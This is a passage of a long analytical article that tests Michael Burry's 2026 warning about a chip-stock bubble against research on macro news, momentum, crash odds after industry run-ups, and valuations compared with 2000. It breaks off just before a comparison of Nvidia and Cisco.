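A Princeton thesis, *Public Information and Financial Markets* (2026), offers Burry at most weak support. It covers five sector stock funds from 2021 to 2025. Most economic releases had no statistically significant effect on the funds' prices over the next 5, 10 or 30 minutes, although jobs data did move energy stocks. The support is weak because five years contain only 60 monthly reports, too few to reliably detect effects as small as those in the thesis.

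#### Days and quarters

Economic news explains much more of the stock market's movement over a quarter than over a day. *Decoding Equity Market Reactions to Macroeconomic News* (Modugno and Palazzo, 2025) combined surprises in 86 data series into two indexes, one for economic activity and one for prices. The indexes gave more weight to releases that more Bloomberg terminal users had set alerts for. From 2003 to 2019, the paper's model explained only 2% of the daily variation in the S&P 500, even with surprises from the Federal Reserve and the previous day's return included, but 34% of the quarterly variation.

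The gap arises because economic news has a lasting effect on prices, while much of the other daily movement cancels out over a few weeks. Good news about economic activity also came before real improvements at companies. Sales were about 3% higher a year after a quarter of unusually favorable surprises.

Taken literally, Burry's sentence about jobs and sentiment would have been close to true on almost any day in those 17 years. To show that something had changed, he would have needed evidence that months of bad economic news no longer held prices back. Modugno and Palazzo's data end before the AI boom, and Zhao and colleagues' data include its first three years but average them with the previous twelve, so neither paper establishes whether the market became less sensitive in 2026.

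#### When bad news is good news

Stocks can show a weak average response to economic data even when investors are paying attention, because the same news can raise prices at some times and lower them at others. Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan (2005), in *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News*, found that news of rising unemployment usually lifted stocks when the economy was growing and lowered them when it was shrinking. Such news means that profits are likely to fall, which hurts stocks, and that interest rates are likely to fall, which helps them. It also affects the extra return investors demand for holding shares. Stocks usually rise on the news during expansions because interest rates matter most then, and fall in recessions, when profits matter most.

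If that is right, a study that combines data from good and bad times can find a coefficient near zero even though every report moved the market. The same cancellation can happen within one day, when some investors buy because of the profits and others sell because of the interest rates. Modugno and Palazzo dispute the finding. In their quarterly data, the response to news about economic activity was positive and about equally strong whether unemployment and interest rates were high or low. They argue that earlier researchers went wrong by studying one release at a time. A test of Burry's claim could avoid this dispute by measuring the size of price moves after a release, regardless of direction.

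Consumer sentiment is an even less reliable guide to share prices. Kenneth Fisher and Meir Statman found in *Consumer Confidence and Stock Returns* (2003) that low stock returns had generally followed high consumer confidence. On that evidence, low confidence is no reason to expect share prices to fall, and it is less surprising that sentiment hit a record low on the day stocks hit a record high.

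### Whose economy the index reflects

The milder version of Burry's claim, that AI outweighs economic news, has a fairly innocent explanation. Many of the companies that dominate the index owe their profit growth to AI spending rather than consumer spending, so a family that puts off buying a car does little harm to Micron's sales of memory for data centers.

Global stock gains were concentrated too. In April, 13 stocks, all with ties to AI, produced about half the gains of a global index of about 4,250 stocks, according to the index company FTSE Russell, cited in Wealth Professional's *AI frenzy masks fragile market foundations as macro cracks widen*.

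Shares in companies that do depend on households still reacted to economic news, which suggests that this explanation fits better than general indifference to the economy. On 8 May the travel company Expedia fell 9% after saying that the conflict in the Middle East was hurting demand. In the following week, as oil prices and bond yields rose, a fund of homebuilders lost 7.0% and the S&P 500's consumer discretionary sector, which includes carmakers and many retailers, lost 3.1%, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). Energy companies gained 6.8%. The S&P 500 as a whole rose 0.1%, so the index reflected almost none of these moves.

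This reassurance is limited because AI companies depend on household spending more than one would guess from their share prices. Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising, much of it for consumer goods, and Amazon sells to households directly. The profits help pay for their AI chips. A serious fall in consumer spending would probably reduce chip orders eventually, even if a bad sentiment survey didn't help investors predict next quarter's orders.

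Stocks can also influence sentiment. The University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for November 2026* (2026) showed that overall sentiment rose 6% on the month but fell 5% among people with the largest stock portfolios, after a turbulent period in the markets. By then respondents also expressed more worry about a possible AI bubble, though far more of them worried about the cost of living.

### The week after the warning

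The five trading days after Burry's post offer a small test with some large surprises in it.

| Date | News | SOX | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Home sales slightly below forecast | +2.3% | +0.2% |
| 12 May | Consumer prices up 0.6%, matching the forecast | −3.0% | −0.2% |
| 13 May | Producer prices up 1.4%, against a forecast of 0.4% | +2.6% | +0.6% |
| 14 May | Strong results from Cisco | +0.5% | +0.8% |
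| 15 May | Oil prices and bond yields higher | about −3.8% | about −1.3% |

The figures for 15 May are what the other four days and the *Weekly Wrap*'s totals for the week imply.

On Tuesday 12 May, chip stocks led the market down after an inflation report, which looks like clear evidence against Burry. Consumer prices had risen 3.8% in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the fastest increase since May 2023. High inflation tends to keep interest rates high, which hurts companies whose profits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today. At 9% it is worth $42, or about 9% less, while the value of $100 due next year falls by less than 1%. Investors may also have worried about data centers in particular. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said they had taken the inflation figure "as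 a signal that data center construction could slow", according to Oninvest's *High inflation interrupted chipmakers' rally*.

But the report alone can't explain a 3% fall. The monthly increase matched Briefing.com's consensus, and by Zhao and colleagues' estimates, even a typical-sized surprise would have lowered the S&P 500 by only about 0.1%. Oil rose 4.3% that day to $102 a barrel. According to a late-morning *Stock Market Update* (2026), South Korea's policy chief had suggested an "AI dividend" funded by taxing the industry. Some investors were also taking profits in stocks such as Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, which fell 11.5% after gaining 8.4% the day before.

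Wednesday's trading supports Burry's view better. Producer prices, which businesses receive for their goods and services, rose a percentage point more than forecasters had expected. Stocks opened lower but soon recovered. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite closed at records, and chip stocks roughly made up Tuesday's loss. The equal-weight S&P 500 fell 0.4%, so the typical company did worse than the index. But producer prices usually have little effect on stocks, and even a surprise of five standard deviations would lower the S&P 500 by only about 0.1%. Nvidia also had good news, since its chief executive was joining President Trump's trip to China.

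In this one week, chip stocks fell on the day of an inflation report that matched the forecast and rose on the day of one that was far worse than expected. That fits Burry's view that individual releases weren't driving them. But they may still have been responding to the economy, since they fell nearly 4% on Friday as bond yields and oil prices climbed.

### How a rise can feed itself

Burry also claimed that stocks were "going straight up because they have been going straight up". Economists have studied several ways this can happen, and they disagree about its consequences.

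#### Momentum

*Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993), by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman, described the best-known pattern. They ranked US stocks by their returns over the previous six months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short, and held both positions for another six months. From 1965 to 1989 the strategy earned about 12% a year on average. Recent winners tended to keep winning for a while, though part of the gain disappeared over the following two years.

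That study compares stocks with one another, so it is better evidence on whether Micron would outperform a bank stock than on whether a whole index would keep rising. Tobias Moskowitz, Yao Hua Ooi and Lasse Pedersen studied whole markets in *Time Series Momentum* (2012), using futures on stock indexes, bonds, currencies and commodities. A market that had risen over the past year tended to rise further over the next few months, and part of the gain later reversed.

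Momentum has two main explanations. Investors may react too slowly to good news, so that the price takes months to reach the right level and has no reason to fall back afterward. Or investors may buy because the price has risen and push it too high, in which case it should eventually fall. Chip stocks in April could fit either explanation, because analysts were raising their profit forecasts throughout the climb.

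#### Feedback trading

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann developed the second explanation in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). In their model, well-informed speculators make overpricing worse, whereas economists had usually assumed that such speculators correct it by selling.

Suppose a share is worth $100, and a few speculators learn of good news that makes it worth $110. They know that other investors buy whatever has just gone up, so they bid the price to $115, hoping to sell to them. These trend followers see a 15% gain and push the price to $120, and the speculators sell. Once everyone can see what the company is worth, the price drops to $110.

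Half of the $20 rise in this example was justified, and only the other half reverses. Similarly, feedback trading could have pushed chip stocks well above their value, and after a crash they could still be far higher than in March. For prices to return to where they started, in what Burry called a "complete reversal", the good news about AI orders would also have to turn out to be wrong.

The model also explains why a skeptic might hold an overpriced stock, because an investor who thinks others will keep buying can profit if he sells before they stop. Burry's warning against betting on one's ability to sell near the top applies to this strategy. Oninvest reported that Chris Murphy of Susquehanna, a trading firm, expected the losses of 12 May to be short-lived because "the fear of missing out is still everywhere". Chip stocks rebounded the next day.

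#### Index funds and leveraged funds

Rising prices don't force index funds to buy, though people often blame these funds for bubbles. If Nvidia's shares double, an ordinary S&P 500 fund's holding of Nvidia doubles in value without any trading. The fund buys when savers add money, which it spreads across every company in proportion to its size. That supports the market as a whole more than it favors the latest winners. The support fades gradually if savers stop adding money, and the fund has to sell if they withdraw it.

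Index funds have to buy a stock when it joins their index, and a stock often joins because its price has soared. On 11 May Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers, rose 16.5% after news that it would enter the Nasdaq-100 a week later. Expected buying by funds probably explains only part of the jump, since Coherent, a rival, rose 13% the same day on news that President Trump had invited its executives to join the China trip. A rise caused only by such buying should fade once the funds have bought their shares, because the company earns no more than before.

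Leveraged funds have to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which should make daily swings larger. They usually trade near the end of the day, so the extra movement should appear late in the session and partly reverse over the next few days. But on 12 May, chip stocks recovered about half of their losses in the afternoon, when the leveraged funds would have been selling. Other investors must have chosen to buy more than the funds sold.

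## Whether the price pattern matched 1999–2000

Chip stocks rose almost as fast in the spring of 2026 as they had in the last two months before the dot-com peak. Over one or two years, the dot-com rise was much larger. Burry's most precise comparison used the two-month period, where the resemblance is strongest.

### The comparisons Burry published

In April, Burry posted a chart of the SOX since 2000 and wrote "I know the SOX will return to earth", according to Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'*. In May he added the overlay of 1996–2000 and BTIG's figures for ten soaring stocks. On 2 June, under the words "History repeats", he set the previous two months beside the two months before the peak of 10 March 2000. Suresh (2026), in *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu*, reported his figures:

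| Index | Two months to 2 June 2026 | Two months to 10 March 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | 92% | 99% |
| Nasdaq-100 | 33.4% | 37.3% |

Burry's 92% probably covers slightly more than two months. The SOX rose 69% in April and May combined, according to Axios' *AI boom in stocks is gaining momentum* (2026), and ended May at 12,829.38, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*, so it closed March at about 7,590. It then rose every day for the next few weeks. A 92% gain from 2 April to 2 June would therefore have put it above 14,570, at least 14% higher than two trading days earlier.

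Burry almost certainly started from the low of 30 March. The index was then at about 7,100, since StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher* reported a gain of nearly 50% from that low to 24 April. A 92% rise from 7,100 gives a more believable level of about 13,600 on 2 June. Starting three trading days later, on 2 April, would have reduced the gain to 80% at most. He may have started from a low in January 2000 too, which would make the comparison fair.

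Measuring by calendar months leaves less room to choose the start and end dates, and the result also supports Burry. Axios found that the SOX had risen by as much as 69% in two months only once before, in January and February 2000.

### The ten stocks that rose 784%

Jonathan Krinsky, BTIG's chief market technician, calculated that the ten best performers in the Nasdaq-100 had gained an average of 784% in a year. In the year before the March 2000 peak, the ten best had gained 622%. Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* listed the ten for 2026 as Sandisk, Western Digital, Seagate, Micron, Intel, Lam Research, AMD, Warner Bros. Discovery, Marvell and Applied Materials. The list doesn't include Nvidia, Apple or Microsoft, so some reports can't be right in calling these the ten largest companies by market value.

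The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary* called the group the "top 10 AI stocks". That is more accurate, but the group includes Warner Bros. Discovery, a film and television company.

Sandisk, which makes storage chips, accounts for much of the average. Its stock rose more than thirtyfold in about 14 months, according to wsissener's *The Big Short Is the Wrong Script*. If its gain over the year was 3,000%, it contributed 300 of the 784 points, and the other nine stocks rose by an average of about 540%, which is still extraordinary. But picking the ten best stocks out of a hundred after the fact measures the extremes of the market, where gains can be very large even in a year when the typical stock does little.

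The percentage gains also make the gap between the two periods look bigger than it was. The 2026 winners' 784% gain turned $100 into $884, and the 1999–2000 winners' 622% gain turned it into $722, so investors in the 2026 winners ended up with about 22% more.

Krinsky drew a milder conclusion from these figures than Burry did. He thought chip companies' finances were clearly better than in 2000, when the SOX began an 84% fall, and he warned of a 25% to 30% drop. He also thought chip stocks looked to be at a short-term peak on 6 May, the day of his note, but by the end of the month the SOX was 9% above even its 8 May close. wsissener objects that Sandisk's expected profits, like Micron's, had risen even faster than its share price.

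### Gains over one and two years

The SOX gained 163.6% in the year to 8 May 2026, according to thruthecycle. Its two-year gain was slightly smaller, at about 156% from a close of 4,605.35 on 2 May 2024 (YCharts, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)*, 2024). The index lost a little in the first of those years, which included a fall of almost 40% between July 2024 and April 2025.

The SOX gained more than 250% in the two years before its March 2000 peak. It rose from 183 in late 1998 to 1,362 at the peak, according to StockCharts. PortfoliosLab's *PHLX Semiconductor Index (^SOX)* shows that the 1998 low was 53% below the August 1997 high, which puts that high at about 390. The index was still below that level in March 1998. It returned to it on 20 January 1999 and then rose by roughly 250% in less than 14 months.

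Traders also measure how far a price is from its 200-day average, the mean closing price over the previous 200 trading days. A wide gap means most of the rise is recent. The SOX was 48% above this average on 24 April 2026, according to StockCharts. The average moves slowly, so the gap must have been about 60% by 8 May.

The gap between the SOX and its 200-day average was wider in March 2000. The index had doubled in two months from about 680. Even if it had spent the rest of the 200 days at 680, the average would have been about 755 and the index 80% above it. The SOX was below 680 for much of 1999, so the gap was probably larger.

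| Measure of the SOX | 2026 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in two months | 69% (April and May) | 99% (to 10 March) |
| Gain in about a year | 164% (12 months to 8 May) | roughly 250% (14 months to the peak) |
| Gain in two years | 156% (to 8 May) | more than 250% (to the peak) |
| Distance above 200-day average | about 60% (8 May) | at least 80% (at the peak) |

JPMorgan's chart analysts reached a similar view in late May. They called the rise in chip stocks extreme but thought it would have to continue for several more months to match the one in the late 1990s and 2000, Axios reported.

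Other steep climbs in the SOX ended differently from the one in 2000. Bespoke's *Documenting the Rally* noted during the spring rally that the index was 33% above its 50-day average. It had previously been that far above the average only in December 1998, March 2000 and November 2002. The index more than tripled in the 15 months after December 1998, and November 2002 came shortly after the lowest point of the bust. Selling chip stocks at each of those three points would have been right only in March 2000.

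### How an overlay can mislead

Anyone who overlays one price line on another has to choose where each line starts, what vertical scale to use and where the historical line ends. Each choice can make the lines look more alike, and the choice of starting points can also change the prediction.

#### The start date

Press accounts of Burry's 6 May overlay give only the years it compared, 1996 to 2000 and 2022 onward. The natural way to align the two periods is at their lows, because the SOX had roughly halved before each climb. According to PortfoliosLab, the lows came on 24 July 1996 and 14 October 2022. The 1996 low was 1,325 days before the peak of 10 March 2000. The same interval after the 2022 low ends on 31 May 2026, just over three weeks after Burry's post about the long drive.

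But each climb also had a large fall in the middle, and the two can be matched equally well at the lows of those falls. The first low came on 8 October 1998, 519 days before the peak. The second came on 8 April 2025, and 519 days later is 9 September 2026. On this match, 8 May 2026 corresponds to early November 1999, before the SOX doubled in the final two months of its climb. The comparison can therefore put the 2026 rally either three weeks from its end or before its steepest part, depending on which points are matched.

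Two other reasonable starting points give two more dates:

| Points matched | Implied peak |
|---|---|
| Start of 1996 and start of 2022 | 10 March 2026 |
| Lows of July 1996 and October 2022 | 31 May 2026 |
| Start of the falls of September 1995 and December 2021 | 26 June 2026 |
| Lows of October 1998 and April 2025 | 9 September 2026 |

The earliest date is almost three weeks before the spring rally began.

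#### The scale

In February 2014, Mark Hulbert described a well-known chart in a MarketWatch column, *Scary 1929 Market Chart Gains Traction*. It laid the Dow Jones average since mid-2012 over the Dow of 1928–29. The lines matched so closely that a crash seemed weeks away, but the Dow finished 2014 about 7.5% higher.

The two lines had separate vertical scales, which made the climbs look equally steep. The Dow had nearly doubled before its 1929 peak but had risen only about 30% from mid-2012 to the end of 2013. Plotting both as percentage gains would have removed most of the resemblance. Burry's June comparison doesn't have this flaw because it compares percentage gains, 92% and 99%, which are close.

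#### The end point

Burry's comparisons share another weakness with the 1929 chart. He ended the historical period at its known peak, 10 March 2000, and the modern period on the day he was writing, 2 June 2026. This matched 2 June with the 2000 peak, but prices up to that day could not show whether the modern rally had peaked. The 92% figure would have been the same even if prices had gone on to double again.

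The remedy is to collect every steep climb and count how many led to a crash.

### What followed other steep climbs

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) did this for US industries. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts.

The study divided US companies into 48 industries and looked for "run-ups" between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also needed a return of at least 50% over five years, which excluded shares that were merely recovering from a slump. The study counted a run-up when an industry first qualified, then counted no others in that industry for two years. It defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the two years after the industry qualified.

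Of the 40 run-ups, 21 led to a crash and 19 didn't. In a randomly chosen two-year period, an industry had only a 14% chance of crashing. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with higher and lower thresholds, and with industry sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012:

| Minimum two-year gain, total and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
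|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

A very steep climb raises the odds of a crash, but the average return after the 40 US run-ups was 7% in the first year and zero over two years, about the same as the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%, so their returns roughly offset each other. Fama was right that a steep rise doesn't predict unusually low returns on average, although returns were worse after the largest run-ups.

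Nearly half of the US run-ups were not followed by a crash within two years, although Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* expressed the popular view in May 2026 that "parabolic charts almost never end politely". Another large gain was also unlikely, as only 18% of the industries beat the return on safe government debt by 40 percentage points or more over the next two years.

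#### Applying the odds to chip stocks

A run-up belongs in a row of the table only if both its total gain and its gain relative to the market reach that row's threshold. The SOX gained 156% in the two years to 8 May 2026, while the S&P 500 rose about 46%, so the SOX beat the market by about 110 points. That puts it in the 100% row, where roughly half of US run-ups crashed, rather than the bottom row, where 80% did.

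The result depends on which index is used. Greenwood and colleagues weighted companies by their full market value, while the SOX caps Nvidia's weight. The Dow Jones US Semiconductors Index returned 97% in 2023 and 74% in 2024, according to YCharts (2026), so it more than tripled in two years and must have qualified as a run-up by the end of 2024. By that measure, the two-year period for a crash began well before Burry's warning and included the slump that ended in April 2025. The SOX fell 39.66% in that slump, just short of the 40% that counts as a crash.

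The 53% applies to industries that have only just qualified. For any month in which an industry was 100 percentage points ahead of the market, Greenwood and colleagues estimated the chance of a crash at about 35%. The evidence therefore suggests that the chance of a crash as of May 2026 was between a third and a half.

Even that range is less certain than it looks, because many of the 40 US run-ups belonged to the same booms. Four of the crashes came from run-ups in 1928–29 and five from run-ups in 1999–2000, and altogether the 21 crashes fall into about eight groups. The margin of error around 53% would be about 15 points either way if the run-ups were independent, so the actual margin is probably wider.

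Chip stocks are also more volatile than most industries. The SOX had lost more than 45% several times since 1995, so its normal chance of a crash was well above 14%. Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility explained only a modest part of the effect of a run-up.

#### Signs that a run-up will crash

One difference the study found between the run-ups that crashed and the others was acceleration, which it measured as the two-year gain minus the first year's gain. Acceleration averaged 123 percentage points for industries that crashed and 91 for those that didn't. The SOX lost about 3% in the first year, to May 2025, so its acceleration was about 159 points. This comparison is the best statistical support for Burry's emphasis on parabolic prices.

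His critics often reply that chip companies have real, fast-growing sales. In the US data, sales growth did little to distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, because sales were growing quickly in nearly all of them.

The age of the leading companies is more reassuring. In the industries that crashed, younger companies' shares had tended to rise fastest, as they did in the dot-com boom. Many of the biggest winners of 2026, including Intel, Micron, Western Digital and Dell, were decades old.

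#### Later tests

About half of the foreign sectors, which gave Greenwood and colleagues a partly independent check, also crashed. William Goetzmann of Yale studied national stock markets that had doubled in one year and found a smaller increase in the risk of a crash. A whole market is more diversified than one industry, and the two studies also defined a crash differently. *Bubbles for Fama* counts a 40% fall as a crash even if it follows another large rise.

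*NFT Bubbles* (2023) applied the method to digital collectibles and found 1,017 cases in which a collection's average price more than doubled within 24 hours. Prices kept rising at first, but the median case was down 50% within about five hours. The stock studies point in the same direction, though small markets in digital art are a poor guide to the shares of Intel or Micron.

### Why the pattern gives no date

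Among the 21 US industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average after the run-up first qualified, and peaked an average of six months after that point. Nine peaked within three months, four of them immediately. Computer hardware kept rising for 17 months after March 1999 and more than doubled. Electronic equipment, which includes chips, qualified in December 1999 and rose another 31% by March 2000. Its largest fall over the two years was 75%.

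A late peak would also reduce the loss avoided by someone who sold at the time of the warning. A 40% fall from the SOX's close on 8 May would have taken it to about 7,060, almost exactly where it began the year. If it had first risen another 30%, the same fall would have left it at about 9,180, which is 22% below the 8 May close. Neither fall would be the "complete reversal" that Burry's charts of 1929 and 2000 suggested. The SOX took until November 2017 to regain its 2000 high, according to PortfoliosLab, and the Nasdaq Composite took until April 2015, according to Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015).

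Some physicists and economists have tried to predict the date of a crash from the pattern of prices before it. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette's *Crashes as Critical Points* models a bubble in which traders imitate one another more and more until they may all sell at once. Prices have to rise faster as a crash becomes more likely, because traders would otherwise have no reason to stay invested. The model gives a most likely time for the crash, though the bubble can also end without one. The actual date has to be random, because traders would sell beforehand if they knew it.

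Didier Sornette argued in *Critical Market Crashes* that a bubble's end could be placed within about a month. That would be precise enough to test Burry's claim, but it requires fitting a detailed model to the price data, not just noticing that two lines look alike. The overlays of the SOX are much less precise, since reasonable choices of start date move the implied peak by six months.

Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager who also compared the market with the dot-com years, thought it could rise for another one to two years, according to wsissener. In the free part of his 2 June post, *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, Burry acknowledged that his most famous bet, against mortgage bonds, differed in having "a fairly concrete timeline". Many of the home loans behind those bonds had low starting rates that rose after two or three years, so he could estimate when borrowers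 would begin to default. Chip buyers have no set date when they must cut their orders.

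## Whether valuations were as extreme as in 2000

In May 2026, US stocks cost almost as much relative to past profits as they had at the dot-com peak, and the Nasdaq-100 had never cost more relative to sales. But relative to the profits analysts expected, technology stocks cost less than half as much as in March 2000. These measures differ mainly because profit margins were unusually high in 2026, so how valuations compared with those in 2000 depends on whether the margins would last.

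### The Shiller ratio

The economist Robert Shiller uses a version of the P/E that a temporary jump in profits distorts less, as Fortune (2021) explained. His cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, averages profits over ten years:

CAPE = *P* ÷ ((*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*₁₀) ÷ 10)

The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) is the level of a stock index divided by its companies' average annual profit per share over the last ten years, with both adjusted for inflation. On 11 June 2021, the S&P 500 stood at 4,239 and the average profit was $114, so the CAPE was 37.2.

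The Shiller price-to-earnings ratio was 41.6 in May 2026, below its record of 44.2 in December 1999, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry doubles down on his Nvidia and stock market call* (2026). Its average since 1900 is about 17, according to ETF Trends.

#### What high readings have meant

Shiller and the Harvard economist John Campbell reported in 1998 that a high CAPE tended to precede low returns over the next ten years. Their later update, *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, tested what such ratios predict, using US data from 1871 to 2000. If investors pay high prices because they correctly foresee fast profit growth, high ratios should precede fast growth. Mostly they didn't, and share prices fell back toward profits instead. That history is evidence against the hope that profits would catch up with the prices of 2026.

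But the relationship is loose. Thomas and others at the fund company Vanguard found that P/Es explained only about 40% of the variation in stocks' inflation-adjusted returns, and only over long periods. Using Shiller's ten-year average of earnings made little difference.

A high CAPE is a much weaker guide to returns over one year than over ten. LeCompte's *Valuation-based Stock Market Return Expectations* describes models that explained 60% of the variation in ten-year returns but 27% in one-year returns. Those models combined CAPE with other predictors, so CAPE alone would explain less. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Does High CAPE Predict Low Market Returns?* (2024), a high CAPE hasn't predicted poor returns over the following year in recent decades.

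If the CAPE fell from 41.6 to 30 over ten years, the decline would take about 3.2 percentage points a year off investors' returns. That is enough to turn a good investment into a poor one over a decade, but it would be hard to notice in a single year, when stocks often rise or fall by 15% or more.

Even the ten-year forecasts have missed badly. In 1996, when the CAPE was 29, Shiller predicted that investors in the S&P 500 would earn nothing after inflation over the decade to January 2006, according to Project Syndicate's *Semi-Rational Exuberance*. They earned more than 6% a year, despite the dot-com crash. Investors who bought at the end of 1999 lost nearly 30% after inflation over the next ten years, even with dividends included. The ratio was also at 32 in the fall of 2017, when Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) warned that the market was expensive "no matter what adjustments we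 make". The S&P 500 was then around 2,500, and by May 2026 it had almost tripled.

Before the AI boom, the CAPE had been above 40 only around 1999 and 2000. Any estimate of what follows such a reading is therefore based on that one episode or extrapolated from much lower readings.

#### Objections to the measure

Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* that accounting changes had made stocks look more expensive than they were. Since the 1990s, companies have had to report a loss when many of their assets fall in value, but usually can't report a gain when the same assets rise. This lowers average profits, which raises the CAPE.

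The objection was weaker by 2026. The huge write-downs of the 2008 financial crisis had dropped out of the ten-year average, and companies now include changes in the value of many of their investments in their profits. Alphabet's profit for the first quarter of 2026 included $37.7 billion, mostly from the higher estimated value of its stakes in private companies, according to *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026). That gain equaled a third of its revenue. Amazon's profit included $16.8 billion before tax from its investment in Anthropic. Gains like these lower the CAPE, so high valuations for AI startups were making the companies that own stakes in them look cheaper.

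Another objection is that technology companies make up more of the index than they used to, and investors usually pay more for them because they grow faster. The standard CAPE also divides the price of today's companies by the past profits of a partly different group. Ma, Marshall, Nguyen and Visaltanachoti corrected this mismatch in a 2026 paper summarized in Alpha Architect's *CAPE Ratios*. Their version explained more than half of the variation in ten-year returns, even in years they hadn't used to build the model. *Uncloaking CAPE* tested proposed improvements to the ratio and found that most barely changed the figure for the United States.

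Interest rates are a better reason to think 2026 was less extreme. Ten-year US government bonds paid 4.56% in spring 2026 and 6.45% in December 1999, according to ETF Trends. At 2026's forward P/E of 21, $100 of stock brought $4.76 of expected profit a year, slightly more than the same amount in bonds paid. At the 2000 peak, when the forward P/E was about 25, it brought only $4, while bonds paid $6.45, so investors were giving up much more safe income to own stocks.

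### The two peaks side by side

The 2026 figures in this table, and most of those for 2000, come from Butters, Burry, ETF Trends, the Miami Herald and Buchbinder's *Using the Late 90s as a Comp* (2026).

| Measure | May 2026 | Around March 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE of the S&P 500 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Forward P/E of the S&P 500 | 21 | 25 |
| Forward P/E of technology stocks | 25 | 58 |
| Price-to-sales of the Nasdaq-100 | 6.73 (a record) | lower |
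| Net profit margin of the S&P 500 | 14.7% | about 7–8% |
| Yearly free cash flow of the five largest technology companies | $400 billion | $35 billion |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 36% | 25% |

After adjusting for inflation, the top five companies had about six times as much free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2026 as their counterparts in 2000.

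The SOX's forward P/E of 25.6 in 2026 was about the same as that of technology stocks as a whole, and the best comparison for it in 2000 is also the whole technology sector. The investment firm AllianceBernstein put the sector's multiple in 2000 at 53, or 45.8 if every company counts equally, according to Fortune (2020). Even the lower figure is nearly 80% above the SOX's multiple in 2026.

VCP Scanner's *Nasdaq 100 Valuation Dashboard* (2026) gives the Nasdaq-100 a forward P/E of 26.8 on 29 May and a P/E on past profits of 41.2. Barchart's *Ray Dalio Says We're in a Bubble But Nothing Has Pricked It* (2026) reports that the broader Nasdaq Composite reached almost 175 times past profits in the dot-com era. The two indexes differ, and losses at many Composite companies reduced its total profits, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

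In 2026, the S&P 500's ratio of price to expected profits was much closer to its 2000 level than the technology sector's was. Technology made up roughly a third of the index in both years, so the table's figures imply that the rest of the index traded at about 19 or 20 times expected profits each time. By this measure, technology stocks account for nearly all of the difference between the two markets, and they were much cheaper in 2026.

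#### Why the measures disagree

A price-to-sales ratio equals the P/E multiplied by the profit margin. A company that trades at 20 times its profits and keeps 10 cents of each dollar of sales as profit trades at 2 times its sales. If it keeps 30 cents, the same P/E gives a price of 6 times sales. The record price-to-sales ratio of 6.73 that Burry cited is consistent with the lower P/Es because companies in the index were keeping more of their revenue as profit.

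Forward P/Es can look low when forecasts are too optimistic. Analysts expected technology companies in the S&P 500 to increase their profits by 38% a year over the long term, according to Montgomery Investment Management's *Nothing to See Here*. That rate would multiply profits by five in five years. The highest forecast of the dot-com era was 28.7%.

Rising profit forecasts had already made the market look cheaper even as prices went up. *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500* (Butters, 2025) reported that the index's forward P/E was 23.1 on 29 October 2025. By 7 May 2026 the index was 6% higher, but expected profits had risen 17%, which brought the ratio down to 21.

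#### Companies without profits

The share of newly public companies that lose money isn't a very good sign of a bubble. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that about 80% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2000 were unprofitable, but the share was about the same in 2018.

The chip rally of 2026 was mostly in profitable companies. Analysts expected all 15 companies in Bank of America's comparison of chip stocks, reported by Benzinga, to make a profit in 2026. Some were still very expensive. The chip designer Arm traded at 153 times its expected profit for the year, and Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect processors, traded at 102 times.

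In a paid post quoted in Webull's *I Paid for Michael Burry’s New $400 Substack*, Burry disputed the popular view that profitless internet companies drove the Nasdaq in 2000. According to Rogelberg, he wrote that the leaders were "highly profitable large-caps" and named Microsoft, Intel, Dell and Cisco. If he is right, companies' profits in 2026 don't set that market apart from the one in 2000.

### Nvidia and Cisco

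Cisco is the main example in Burry's argument. It sold the equipment that directed internet traffic, and phone and internet companies bought huge quantities of it as they built their networks. Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, and it briefly became the world's most valuable company. Then those companies stopped ordering, and Cisco's shares lost more than 80% of their value.

Burry thinks Nvidia has the same position in the AI boom that Cisco had in the dot-com bubble. Hyperscalers provided about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. According to The Deep Dive's *Burry Says Nvidia Is ‘Clearly Cisco’* (2026), he wrote, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron." Enron was an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

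In late May, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85% in a year. Here is how it compared with Cisco at the peak:

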